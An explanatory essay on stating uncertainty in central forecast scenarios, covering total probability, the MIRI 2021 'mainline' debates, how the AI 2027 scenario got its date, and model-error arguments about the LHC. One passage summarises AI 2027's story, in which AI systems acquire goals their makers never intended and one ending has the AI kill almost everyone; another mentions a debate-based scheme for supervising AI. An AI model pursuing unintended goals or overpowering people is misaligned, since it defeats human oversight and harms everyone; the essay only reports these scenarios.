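# Central forecast scenarios whose key assumptions may be false: how to state the uncertainty

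## What a central scenario is and what it rests on

A central scenario, which many forecasters call the mainline, is the account of the future that a forecaster treats as the main case. Treasuries base budgets on central scenarios, electricity companies use them to decide what to build, and people who estimate the risk of a global catastrophe often argue from them. A central scenario usually depends on a handful of assumptions that nobody can check in advance, such as that a trade route will stay open or that a law will remain in force after the next election. Forecasters, statisticians and planners disagree about how to state the uncertainty when one of those assumptions may be false.

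The word "central" can mislead, because a central scenario may be unlikely to happen. A forecaster who gives five possible futures probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent will probably treat the first as the main case, even though there is a 70 percent chance that one of the others will happen instead.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast here means a probability for an outcome that someone can later check, such as a 30% chance of rain on the afternoon of a wedding. A scenario is a connected story about how things might go. In one scenario for the wedding, a storm arrives during the speeches and the guests run for the barn. A plan is a set of actions, such as hiring a marquee.

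*Anticipating the Future* (2025), a short guide to the vocabulary, defines a forecast more broadly, as a quantitative estimate that draws on past and current data. The standard definition of a scenario in climate research comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its *Annex I Glossary* defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future that follows from a consistent set of assumptions about what drives events, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook, describes planning as a later step, which is to work out which actions would make the forecast match the goal.

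Forecasters normally intend a forecast to describe a likely outcome, but a scenario may have a low probability, as OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* notes, and still be useful. The US Energy Information Administration, for example, publishes long-range "projections" of energy supply and demand. Legal Planet's *Scenarios* (2018) points out that these assume no change in technology or policy and leave out oil boycotts and revolutions. At least one such change or disruption is nearly certain over ten or twenty years, so nobody should expect the projections to come true. But an analyst can use them as a reference point to measure how far a boycott would shift the energy system.

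The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background note for a workshop, says that many users promptly drop the cautionary language around projections and treat them as predictions. Central scenarios are more likely than most to be misread this way. They are written as stories but presented as the main case, so readers naturally take them as forecasts.

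### Why an exact story almost never comes true

The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making points out that a forecast drawn as a single line on a chart has essentially no probability of being exactly right, but a region around the line can have a substantial one. Similarly, a commuter might have an 80% chance of arriving at work between 8:35 and 8:50, but almost no chance of arriving at exactly 8:41 and 17 seconds. Each decimal place added to the prediction makes that chance smaller. The US National Hurricane Center already shows a range by drawing a storm's future track as a cone that widens with time.

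Stories made up of separate events behave in much the same way. If a story has twenty independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all twenty come true is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. The chance that no more than three fail is about 87%. So a critic who gives the story one chance in eight and an author who thinks events will go roughly like this can both be right, because they are judging different claims. The author's probability means little until the author says which similar futures count as "roughly like this".

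Drawing that boundary can be awkward. In *The Scenario Culture*, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) consider a set of energy scenarios, each with its own path for the price of electricity. The real price will almost certainly follow none of them, and they regard a probability for any one path as arguably meaningless. Grouping the paths into "high", "medium" and "low" prices helps, but someone still has to decide what number "high" stands for in a model.

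A forecaster who writes a single scenario also has to choose which point in the range to describe. Two common choices are the mode, which is the single most likely value, and the median, which has a 50% chance on either side. Suppose a builder refitting a kitchen sees no chance of finishing before week six, a 20% chance of finishing in week six, 15% in week seven, 15% in week eight, and the other 50% spread thinly over weeks nine to twenty. The mode is week six, and the median is the end of week eight. If the householder plans a party for the end of week six, there is an 80% chance that the kitchen won't be ready, even though that is the most likely week for the work to finish.

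### What holds the story up

A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would substantially change the forecast or plan built on it. The term comes from Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book about a method for finding the weak points of a plan. Other details matter less: a scenario about a port would still mostly hold if it were wrong about the colour of the cranes, and perhaps even about the year they arrive.

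Dewar's example is a romantic dinner. The other person's availability is a load-bearing assumption, since there is no dinner without it. An assumption is vulnerable if it is likely to fail. This one may be very vulnerable on a first date but is fairly solid for a spouse's birthday. Dangerous surprises come from assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Some of these are hard to find because the planner never noticed making them. For example, the planner may take for granted that the guest likes seafood, and so never estimate how likely that is.

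Other doubts concern the reasoning that leads from the assumptions to the outcome. Suppose a driver estimates the time for a 120-kilometre trip by dividing distance by speed. If the average speed could be anything from 80 to 100 kilometres an hour, the trip takes between 72 and 90 minutes. This is parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers put into a model whose form is taken as right. But if the road may end at a river with an hourly ferry, the estimate could be wrong whatever speed the driver uses, because the formula leaves out the ferry. Doubt about the form of the model or the soundness of the argument is called model uncertainty.

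A forecaster can be right about every assumption and still get the outcome wrong. Wheatcroft and colleagues expect some gap between a model's output and the real world even when events unfold exactly as the scenario describes. They expect a larger gap for unusual scenarios, because the model may not suit them.

### The arithmetic of a doubtful assumption

A port authority estimates a 0.7 probability that its cargo will double within ten years if a nearby canal stays open. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another holds. The probability of E given A, written P(E|A), equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A. A forecast with such a condition is a conditional forecast.

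The authority also thinks the canal has a 0.8 chance of staying open. If it closes, cargo might still double, perhaps because a new mine opens inland, but the authority gives that only 0.1. Doubling can come about in two ways which exclude each other, with the canal open or with it closed, so the total is the sum of the two. This is the rule of total probability:

P(E) = P(E|A)P(A) + P(E|not A)P(not A)

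P(double) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58

Of a hundred imagined futures, the canal stays open in eighty, and cargo doubles in fifty-six of those. The canal closes in the other twenty, and cargo doubles in two of them. Cargo therefore doubles in fifty-eight of the hundred, so the authority's forecast is 0.58. If its annual report gives the figure as 0.7, which is fifty-six out of eighty, the authority has treated the canal as certain to stay open.

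The calculation needs three numbers from the forecaster: how likely the assumption is, how likely the outcome is if the assumption holds, and how likely the outcome is if it fails. The third is most often left out. Leaving it out leads to a second mistake, which is to multiply 0.8 by 0.7 and stop at 0.56. That treats doubling as impossible once the canal closes. Here the result is only two percentage points too low. If the port also had a good railway, and the chance of doubling with a closed canal were 0.5, the right answer would be 0.66 and the result would be ten points too low.

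The third number can exceed the second. A port on the longer route, for example, would gain traffic if the canal closed. If its traffic had a 0.9 chance of doubling in that case, the overall forecast would be 0.74, higher than the 0.7 forecast for an open canal. Doubt about an assumption can therefore raise or lower a forecast, depending on what the forecaster expects if the assumption fails.

Dewar's two properties can also be expressed as numbers here. The canal's vulnerability is the 0.2 chance that it closes. The weight it bears in this forecast is the gap between 0.7 and 0.1, which is 0.6, so each rise of ten percentage points in the chance of closure lowers the forecast by six. If the gap were zero, the authority could ignore the canal for this forecast.

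### The number people leave out

The best direct evidence of the omission comes from experiments on ordinary people. Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, asked online participants to predict a US stock index three months ahead. Participants read that analysts saw a 70% chance that a foreign government would raise public spending and a 30% chance that it would cut it. In one version, the market was unlikely to rise either way, and the average prediction was a gain of 0.33%. In another, the experimenters changed only the 30% case, so that a spending cut would probably lift the market. The average prediction was 0.37%, but by their calculation it should have been 1.75%. When they changed the 70% case instead, the average prediction rose to 3.57%. Participants were told in words, though not given a figure, how the market would probably respond to a spending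 cut, and this made no detectable difference to their predictions.

One could reasonably object that someone asked for a future value might report the mode, which depends very little on the 30% case. Johnson and Hill reply that every participant would have had to read the question that way to produce this result. Their earlier experiment is probably the better answer, because it asked for the probability of a rise, which must take both cases into account under the rule of total probability. Participants gave an average of 28.8% when a rise was unlikely in both cases and 30.3% when it was likely in the less probable one. Given their other judgements, the second figure should have been about 37.6%. They predicted as if the likelier case were certain, even though they had put its probability at about 83%.

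*Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports the same pattern across eight studies and attributes it to the difficulty of simulating outcomes in hypothetical worlds. That explanation fits the port rather well, because the authority has a detailed picture of trade with the canal open, which is its central scenario. The canal could close for different reasons, such as war or drought, and nobody has described what would happen in those cases. Professional forecasters may do better than online volunteers, though self-reported investing experience made no difference in Johnson and Hill's samples.

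Anyone who can follow only one branch should follow the likeliest, as Johnson and Hill concede, but this habit makes forecasts change too sharply. If the chance of an open canal falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the port's forecast should fall from 0.46 to 0.34. A forecaster who always assumes the likelier case will instead drop it from 0.7 to 0.1.

### Where the probability goes

One remedy is for the port authority to replace "closed" with named cases, such as closure by war, drought or the operator's bankruptcy, and add a term to the sum for each. The list will still be incomplete. The remainder is the probability reserved for futures that none of the described scenarios covers. For example, a parent waiting for a late teenager might think the bus is the probable cause and a flat phone battery a possible one, and reserve perhaps 10% for causes the parent hasn't thought of.

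Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest doing this formally, by assigning a prior probability to a "something else" scenario. Many scenario teams don't do this. Parson (2008), in *Useful Global-Change Scenarios*, found that climate teams declined even to say how likely emissions were to fall outside their whole set of scenarios. Readers then have to guess that probability, and may easily assume it is zero.

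In the port example, the canal is closed in worlds with a total probability of 20%, and cargo still doubles in worlds that make up two of those twenty points. Calculating this requires an estimate of how likely cargo is to double if the canal closes. Where such an estimate is hard to get, forecasters have taken five main approaches. Some write one concrete scenario in full and keep their probabilities for other outcomes separate, if they give any. Some set aside weight for the chance that their model is wrong, and average its answer with estimates from other models or other sources. Others name several scenarios and divide the probability among them, sometimes leaving a remainder for everything else. Others treat each assumption the forecast depends on as a premise in an explicit argument, and multiply the premises' probabilities together. Finally, some planners give no numbers and look for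 actions that would turn out tolerably whichever assumption fails.

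## Writing one central scenario in full

Some forecasters put most of their effort into a single scenario, detailed enough for a reader to follow events from month to month. A port authority working this way would describe a decade in which the canal stays open, including which ships come, when the new cranes arrive, and who pays for the dredging. It might never estimate the probability of the scenario as a whole.

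People who study risks from AI have argued about whether this is a good way to think. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, held a series of written debates between its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects disaster, and more hopeful researchers. The last debate was *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), and MIRI then closed the series with a public discussion, Bensinger's *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). In that discussion, a commenter called Vaniver asked why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one coherent picture of the future, his "mainline", while other people mostly offered statements that were "not absurd". The people who replied used "mainline" in several different ways.

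### What people meant by "mainline"

Rohin Shah, Yudkowsky's opponent in the last debate, understood a mainline as a confident view of the future that lets a person answer many different questions, each with more than 50% confidence. Someone with a mainline for an election could say who wins, who joins the coalition and what happens to taxes, and would expect to be right on each. Shah thought this was such an obviously bad way to reason that he suspected he had misunderstood.

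Vaniver used "mainline" in a weaker sense, to mean the concrete hypothesis with the largest share of probability, even if that share is below half. Vaniver described often keeping two to five worked-out hypotheses about a situation and shifting probability between them as evidence comes in.

Vaniver also defended having a mainline by comparing it to a startup's plan. A plan in which the whole business works helps the founders, even though they think events are very unlikely to follow it exactly. Without one, they would struggle to decide whom to hire first.

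John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, gave the most careful account in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Suppose someone believes that several things tend to happen in a certain kind of system. They can check whether these things can all happen together by looking for a single example that fits them all. A couple might want a June wedding with a hundred guests and a small budget. If they find one venue that offers all this, they know their wishes are compatible. They may also notice that it only works on a Tuesday, which nobody had mentioned. They have learned almost nothing about whether they will marry there, and Wentworth likewise says that a mainline used in this way need not be probable.

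Nate Soares of MIRI explained what goes wrong without such a check. It is hard to imagine many futures at once, so people think about properties of futures instead, much as they might think of numbers as "odd" or "even". They can then lose track of which properties exclude each other, and end up believing that they can picture a number that is both odd and even. To support that belief, they would need to produce one such number, not point out that 7 is odd and 14 is even. Soares thought that almost nobody visibly tried to describe a single future with all the properties they hoped for from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

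### Why keep only one?

Shah's main objection was that an ideal reasoner keeps a list of hypotheses and reweights them all as evidence arrives, while talking about the mainline sounded to him like keeping one hypothesis and throwing away the rest. He accepted that some questions have a mainline. For example, if it rains, the pavement will get wet, and the exceptions hardly matter. But he saw no reason to expect a mainline for something as complicated as the future.

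Shah also anticipated the reply that nobody can imagine thousands of complete worlds and add up the probabilities of those in which some event happens, so a person who claims to do this may just be glancing at the question and saying 30% out of modesty. He admitted that he only approximates the ideal. He thinks about some worlds in detail, looks for developments that tend to go together, and checks his probabilities for contradictions. He thought this was a better way to deal with a limited brain than considering only one world.

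Soares answered that he was complaining about people who hadn't written out even one concrete scenario, not about people who keep several in mind. He asked Shah to describe a hopeful world to Yudkowsky in full detail.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had debated Yudkowsky earlier in the series, doubted that the word "mainline" was much use for describing beliefs about the future. His own method is closer to random sampling. He imagines some number of futures, and if he notices a contradiction, he starts again with fresh ones. Every future he imagines is improbable, and so is everyone else's mainline. Christiano thought this explained why the debates got stuck. Yudkowsky would reject a hopeful scenario because one feature of it broke a regularity he believed in. The other person would take him to mean that its details were unlikely, which is true of all scenarios, and would not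 find the objection very persuasive.

Vaniver answered that Yudkowsky might be making no predictions about most of the future. It is easy to predict that the number of apples sold will equal the number bought, and much harder to predict the price. A forecaster who makes only the easy kind of prediction could have a mainline even in Shah's demanding sense. This seems right, but it is also a reason not to write the mainline as a story. A story needs details like the price, so the author has to invent them, and readers can't tell them from the confident predictions unless the author marks which are which.

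Shah eventually agreed with Wentworth that looking for a consistent example is very useful, though he wouldn't have called it "mainline prediction". That left little disagreement about the technique, but they still disagreed about whether concrete stories push forecasts in a particular direction.

### Whether detail corrects optimism

Yudkowsky argued in the debate with Shah that any consistent account of how a thing works underneath will give a less optimistic forecast than freely combining the surface properties one would like it to have. He compared hopeful AI researchers to alchemists who want a single metal with the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the healing ability of living flesh. An alchemist who knows nothing about the structure of metals can go on hoping for this indefinitely. Vaniver supported the argument with an example from their own experience. Arrow's impossibility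 theorem proves that no method of ranking three or more candidates from voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Vaniver refused to believe it until they had to write out a complete voting rule and saw that it didn't work.

Shah replied that the error can go either way. Multiplying the probabilities of two properties as if they were independent gives too high an answer when one property makes the other less likely, and too low an answer when it makes the other more likely. In Shah's first example, half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so multiplying implies that 25% are both, when none are. In the second, half are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so multiplying implies that 12.5% are both. The correct figure is 25%, because every number divisible by 4 is even.

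Vaniver's real-world example was an analysis of meat grown from cells in tanks. Larger tanks help with some of the industry's targets and smaller tanks help with others, yet projections assumed progress on all the targets at once. Shah's was OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2. People had listed the abilities it would need, such as long-range planning and coordination with teammates, and thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would show them all. A fairly standard training method was enough because the abilities were easier to achieve together than people had expected.

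Vaniver then pointed out that someone who searches for a solution by considering many combinations of features will tend to stop at one that looks better than it is. Shah agreed that this would be a mistake but denied that he was making it. He gave the example of a person who thinks up ten plans that all depend on the same assumption about the world, which has a 10% chance of being true. If the person treats the plans as independent, they will calculate the chance that at least one works as 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The actual chance is 10%, because the plans succeed or fail together.

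I expect Yudkowsky's rule to hold fairly well for designers, who choose the features they want, and less well for forecasters who are asked about a fixed set of events. These debates involved both design and forecasting, which may be why neither man persuaded the other.

The debate with Shah also gives a small example of how a concrete proposal can reveal a disagreement. Shah had proposed that people might supervise powerful AI by having two systems argue in front of a human judge. When Yudkowsky asked for a version that somebody could build, Shah described two copies of one neural network that answer a question and then discuss it, after which the judge picks a winner to receive the reward. Within minutes, before they got to safety, they found that they disagreed about what such a system could learn. Shah thought that systems trained only on text would eventually learn the kind of thinking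 behind original science, while Yudkowsky doubted that they ever would. They agreed that this version would be too slow to compete with other kinds of AI. However, Shah later explained that he had simplified the proposal because Yudkowsky wanted something concrete, and that he hadn't expected anyone to use this version, so the scenario they examined was not his forecast.

### How *AI 2027* got its date

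In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a much longer concrete story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI systems take over the company's programming in early 2027 and then its research, and within about a year they are far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and, with some luck, builds AI that does what people want.

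AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. That draft was then discarded and the process repeated. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than a hundred people. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, although it acknowledges that being concrete means depicting one of many possible futures.

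The writers faced something like Soares's test when they wrote the hopeful ending. Eli Lifland, one of the five, said in August 2026 in Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team tried for a while to write an ending that would still go well if a pause of two or three months were too short to make the AI safe. They couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic, and settled for an ending in which humanity gets lucky. Their failure matters to anyone who had put a large probability on a long, orderly pause without writing one out, but it is weak evidence, since five people who broadly agree with each other could easily miss a route that exists.

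The date came from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author. When Lifland made the first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. He thought that AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks, which require them to notice and correct their own mistakes over many steps. A few more rounds of larger-scale training, he thought, might fix this. He also thought that, if trends continued, the best systems would reach the top score by the end of 2027 on every test of AI ability he knew of.

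In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, but the story stayed in 2027. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more readable, gave two reasons in his announcement, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025): 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and it "would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly told Filan that the team could adjust the figures for computing power without much trouble, but that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The timing forecasts published alongside the story were mostly finished later, and mainly explained a date that the team had already chosen. Because a long story takes much more work to revise than a probability, a forecaster who has written one has a reason to leave it unchanged.

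### Comparing a mode with a median

Kokotajlo's most likely year came before his median because AGI could not arrive much earlier than 2027 but could arrive decades later. Similarly, the kitchen refit had an 80% chance of running past its most likely week. Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Lifland's median at publication was 2031.

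None of this was obvious to someone who saw only the title. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. The next month their organisation, the AI Futures Project, released a new forecasting model, and newspapers reported that the predicted date had moved later. According to the organisation's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. The *Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. All four treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's inputs.

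Measuring the change from 2027 instead of from the earlier medians exaggerates how far the forecasts moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of the year. Measured from 2027, the delay would be three and a half years. Lifland's median moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035, but measured from 2027 the delay would be seven and a half. The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later but overstated the delay. AI Futures Project conceded that it had not displayed the old medians or the new mode very prominently.

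Lifland told Filan that the team wrote two endings partly because it worried that a single ending would make it look too confident. But the endings share every date until they branch late in the story, so they show readers that the team was unsure whether things would end well and still leave the impression that it was sure about 2027.

### Choosing the likeliest next step

Lifland said *AI 2027* aimed to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the biggest questions, such as whether the AI would have goals its makers never intended, the team wrote what it thought most likely. For finer details, it had to choose among options that were all improbable. For example, it gave the AI a specific set of goals that Lifland remembered rating as perhaps 10 or 20% likely. He accepted this because a specific hypothesis gives people something to disagree with.

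One way to fill in such details is to write down whatever is most likely to happen next at each point. Lifland saw that a story written this way would have too few strange events. If there is a 3% chance of some very strange event each month, then in any given month it most likely won't happen, so the writer leaves it out every time.

If an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the chance that it never happens in 24 months is 0.97^24, or about 48%, so a scenario that leaves it out is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If there are ten independent kinds of event like this, such as a coup, a stock market crash or a major theft of secrets, there are 240 occasions on which one of them could happen.

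P(no strange events) = 0.97^240 ≈ 0.0007

That is about 0.07%, or one chance in 1,500. The average number of strange events is 240 × 0.03 = 7.2, and there is an 82% chance of between four and ten. A typical two years would therefore include about seven events that a careful writer, going month by month, had good reason to leave out.

The story with no strange events is still the most probable single story. A story with exactly one, such as a coup in March of the first year, is about 32 times less likely, because a 3% chance replaces a 97% chance. But there are 240 stories with one strange event and many thousands with two, so together they are far more likely than the story with none.

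The events may not be independent. A war could cause a market crash, for example, so strange events would cluster and quiet periods would be more common than calculated. But the chance that none of the ten happens can't be higher than 48%, the chance that the coup alone doesn't happen. Two years without any of them is therefore less likely than not, however the events are connected.

The same habit makes schedules too short. Suppose each of a project's four consecutive stages has a 50% chance of taking one week, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking five. A planner who picks the most likely length for each stage will promise the work in four weeks. The chance of finishing that quickly is one in sixteen, and the average is 8.4 weeks. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in the debate with Shah, saying that people asked for their expected case give much the same answer as people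 asked for their best case, because both groups picture everything going as planned. The 2027 date doesn't have this fault, because it came from Kokotajlo's overall estimate, not from adding up stages.

Choosing the most likely outcome at each step can also miss the most probable story. Suppose a train company has a 60% chance of keeping its contract. If it does, fares are equally likely to rise, fall or stay the same. If it loses the contract, there is a 90% chance that the state takes over. A writer going step by step will have the company keep its contract and then pick one of the three outcomes for fares, which gives a story with a 20% chance. The story in which the state takes over has a 36% chance. If the writer had never mentioned fares, "the company keeps its contract" would have been the most likely story, at 60%. Which story is most likely therefore depends partly on how finely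 the writer divides the possibilities.

Lifland said that the team had tried to stop the story from becoming too normal, but had probably not gone far enough. He thought they might have done better to include more strange events by sampling them. A writer could do this by giving each kind of event a 3% chance of entering the story each month. The story would then have about the right number of surprises, but almost none of them would actually happen. As Lifland pointed out, critics would correctly say that the strangest one was very unlikely. The writer could respond by sampling again and publishing several stories, which is close to what Christiano said he does in his head.

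## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Sampling several stories gives a forecaster more variety, but if they all rest on the same picture of how the world works, a mistake in that picture will spoil them all. The same is true of a computer model's simulations, even if there are ten thousand of them. Many statisticians and risk analysts therefore treat a model's output as a conditional forecast, which holds only if the model is sound.

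A within-model probability is the probability a model or argument gives an outcome if its assumptions are correct. An all-things-considered probability is the forecaster's final probability, after allowing for errors in the model and for other evidence. To get from the first to the second, the forecaster has to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong and how likely the outcome would be in that case.

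### A risk of one in a billion

The gap between the two is easiest to see with very small risks. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) asks what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument may contain a mistake, and its figure can't fully allow for that. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The report gives P(X|A), but the reader wants P(X), which is calculated in the same way as the port authority's forecast, with "the argument is sound" replacing "the canal is open".

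Suppose the argument has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also only 1 in 1,000.

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so the total would still be about one in a million if the report had said one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a real case in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10^-40. A listener with the same doubts as the reader above would still put the chance at about one in a million.

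When a model gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, doubt about the model raises the estimate because, as Ord and colleagues point out, practically any alternative is higher. The same doubt would lower the estimate if the model made catastrophe almost certain. For probabilities in between, doubt can raise or lower the estimate, as it did with the canal, and the direction is disputed for AI catastrophe.

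This argument might be mistaken too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should accept the report's figure. The other 10% still contributes one in ten million to the overall probability, which is a hundred times the report's figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

Analysts usually divide their doubts into parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. Ord and colleagues thought this left out plain mistakes in the working and failures of the background theory, so they divided an argument into theory, model and calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model says where the asteroid is, how fast it is moving, and whether the other planets matter. The calculation turns all this into a probability. The argument is sound if the theory and model are adequate for the purpose and the calculation is correct:

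P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation)

If these are 99.9%, 99.5% and 99%, the argument has about a 98.4% chance of being sound. Although each part looks reliable, there is about a 1 in 60 chance that at least one of them is wrong.

History has examples of each kind of failure. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which supplies extra heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

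The error rates are harder to find. A study of a large medical database estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Ord and colleagues treated this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. For arithmetic errors, they used data from hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2% of doses wrong despite strong reasons to get them right. They assumed that risk analysts are more careful, though not by many orders of magnitude, and suggested an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation.

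Retractions in medicine may not tell us much about errors in particle physics. But the figures only need to be roughly right to matter. Even an error rate of one in a million would be a thousand times larger than the report's figure of one in a billion.

A larger difficulty is that retraction rates measure how often arguments are flawed, and a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Pythagoras's theorem is still true when a student makes two mistakes in proving it. The probability that a danger is real when the argument against it is flawed, P(X|not A), is a separate number that retraction databases don't contain.

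### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues were writing about a dispute over the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together. It was close to starting up, and some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

People had already had a similar worry about an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. They feared it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each of the roughly thirty steps in its argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

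The safety case did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who asks the question must live on a planet that survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Ord and colleagues take this as proof that experts miss important flaws, which seems right. Yet when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than before. This is only one case, but the flaw apparently didn't mean that the collider was dangerous.

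The main study of black holes at the LHC, by Giddings and Mangano, used several arguments in sequence. Known physics implies that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

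The best remedy Ord and colleagues offer is using several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. If both arguments share an assumption that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, and adding a third argument with the same assumption doesn't lower that minimum.

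Ord and colleagues then asked how unlikely a disaster must be for the LHC to be worth the risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, which they thought generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument, and they wanted people from outside physics to work on the question before anyone treated the safety report as final.

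Some people replied that this argument would also make dropping a pencil seem dangerous, because nobody can rule out that it will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. That is a good answer, but the dispute then becomes how plausible the danger was before anyone wrote a safety report. A physicist who thinks that black holes at the LHC are about as threatening as pencils will put P(X|not A) far below 0.15%. The formula shows that the physicist needs to defend this number, but it can't show that the number is wrong.

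Ord and colleagues expected that allowing for a flawed argument would barely change ordinary probabilities, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. That holds only if the argument is very unlikely to be flawed, and nobody has a model of oil prices or AI progress with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If a model gives an event a 10% chance, but the model has a 30% chance of being wrong and the event has a 50% chance in that case, the event's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 22%.

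### Averaging over models

The 50% in that sum was arbitrary. A forecaster can often do better by writing down some rival models and combining their forecasts. The standard method is Bayesian model averaging, in which each model's weight depends on how well it predicted the data so far.

A water company might want to know whether its reservoir will run low next summer. One model assumes that rainfall varies around a constant average and gives a 5% chance of low water. Another assumes that the region is drying out and gives a 30% chance.

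The company starts with prior probabilities for the models, say 0.6 for constant rainfall and 0.4 for drying. It then works out how probable the rainfall of recent years was under each, say 0.02 and 0.06. (Such numbers are usually small, because any exact record is unlikely. Only their ratio matters.) Multiplying each prior by the matching figure gives 0.012 and 0.024. Dividing both by their total, 0.036, gives weights of one third and two thirds. The forecast is the weighted average of the models' answers:

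P(low) = 1/3 × 0.05 + 2/3 × 0.30 ≈ 0.22

If the company had used only the better model, it would have said 30%. That would not have been a disaster, but using only one model does more harm when the question is how wide a range to give. Suppose two equally credible models predict a harvest of 20 tonnes and 40 tonnes, each with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5. If a farmer picks either model, the standard deviation is 5. If the farmer averages them, it rises to about 11 because it also has to cover the disagreement between them. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then 25 from within each model plus 100 from the gap between them.

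The statistician David Draper made this point in a 1995 paper, *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, using the price of oil as one example. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University ran ten leading models of the oil market under twelve scenarios. Draper weighted the scenarios, averaged over both scenarios and models, and got a much wider range of prices than the reference scenario alone gave.

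The range still wasn't wide enough. Saudi Arabia stopped holding back its production in late 1985, and within months the price of oil had fallen by more than half. The 1986 price was lower than in any of the forum's scenarios, so no weighting of them could have given Draper an average as low as the real price.

### When every model on the list is wrong

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true and that the forecaster doesn't know which. When none is true, more data can make things worse, because the weight concentrates on the least bad model instead of settling on a sensible blend. The forecaster then becomes nearly certain of a model that is false.

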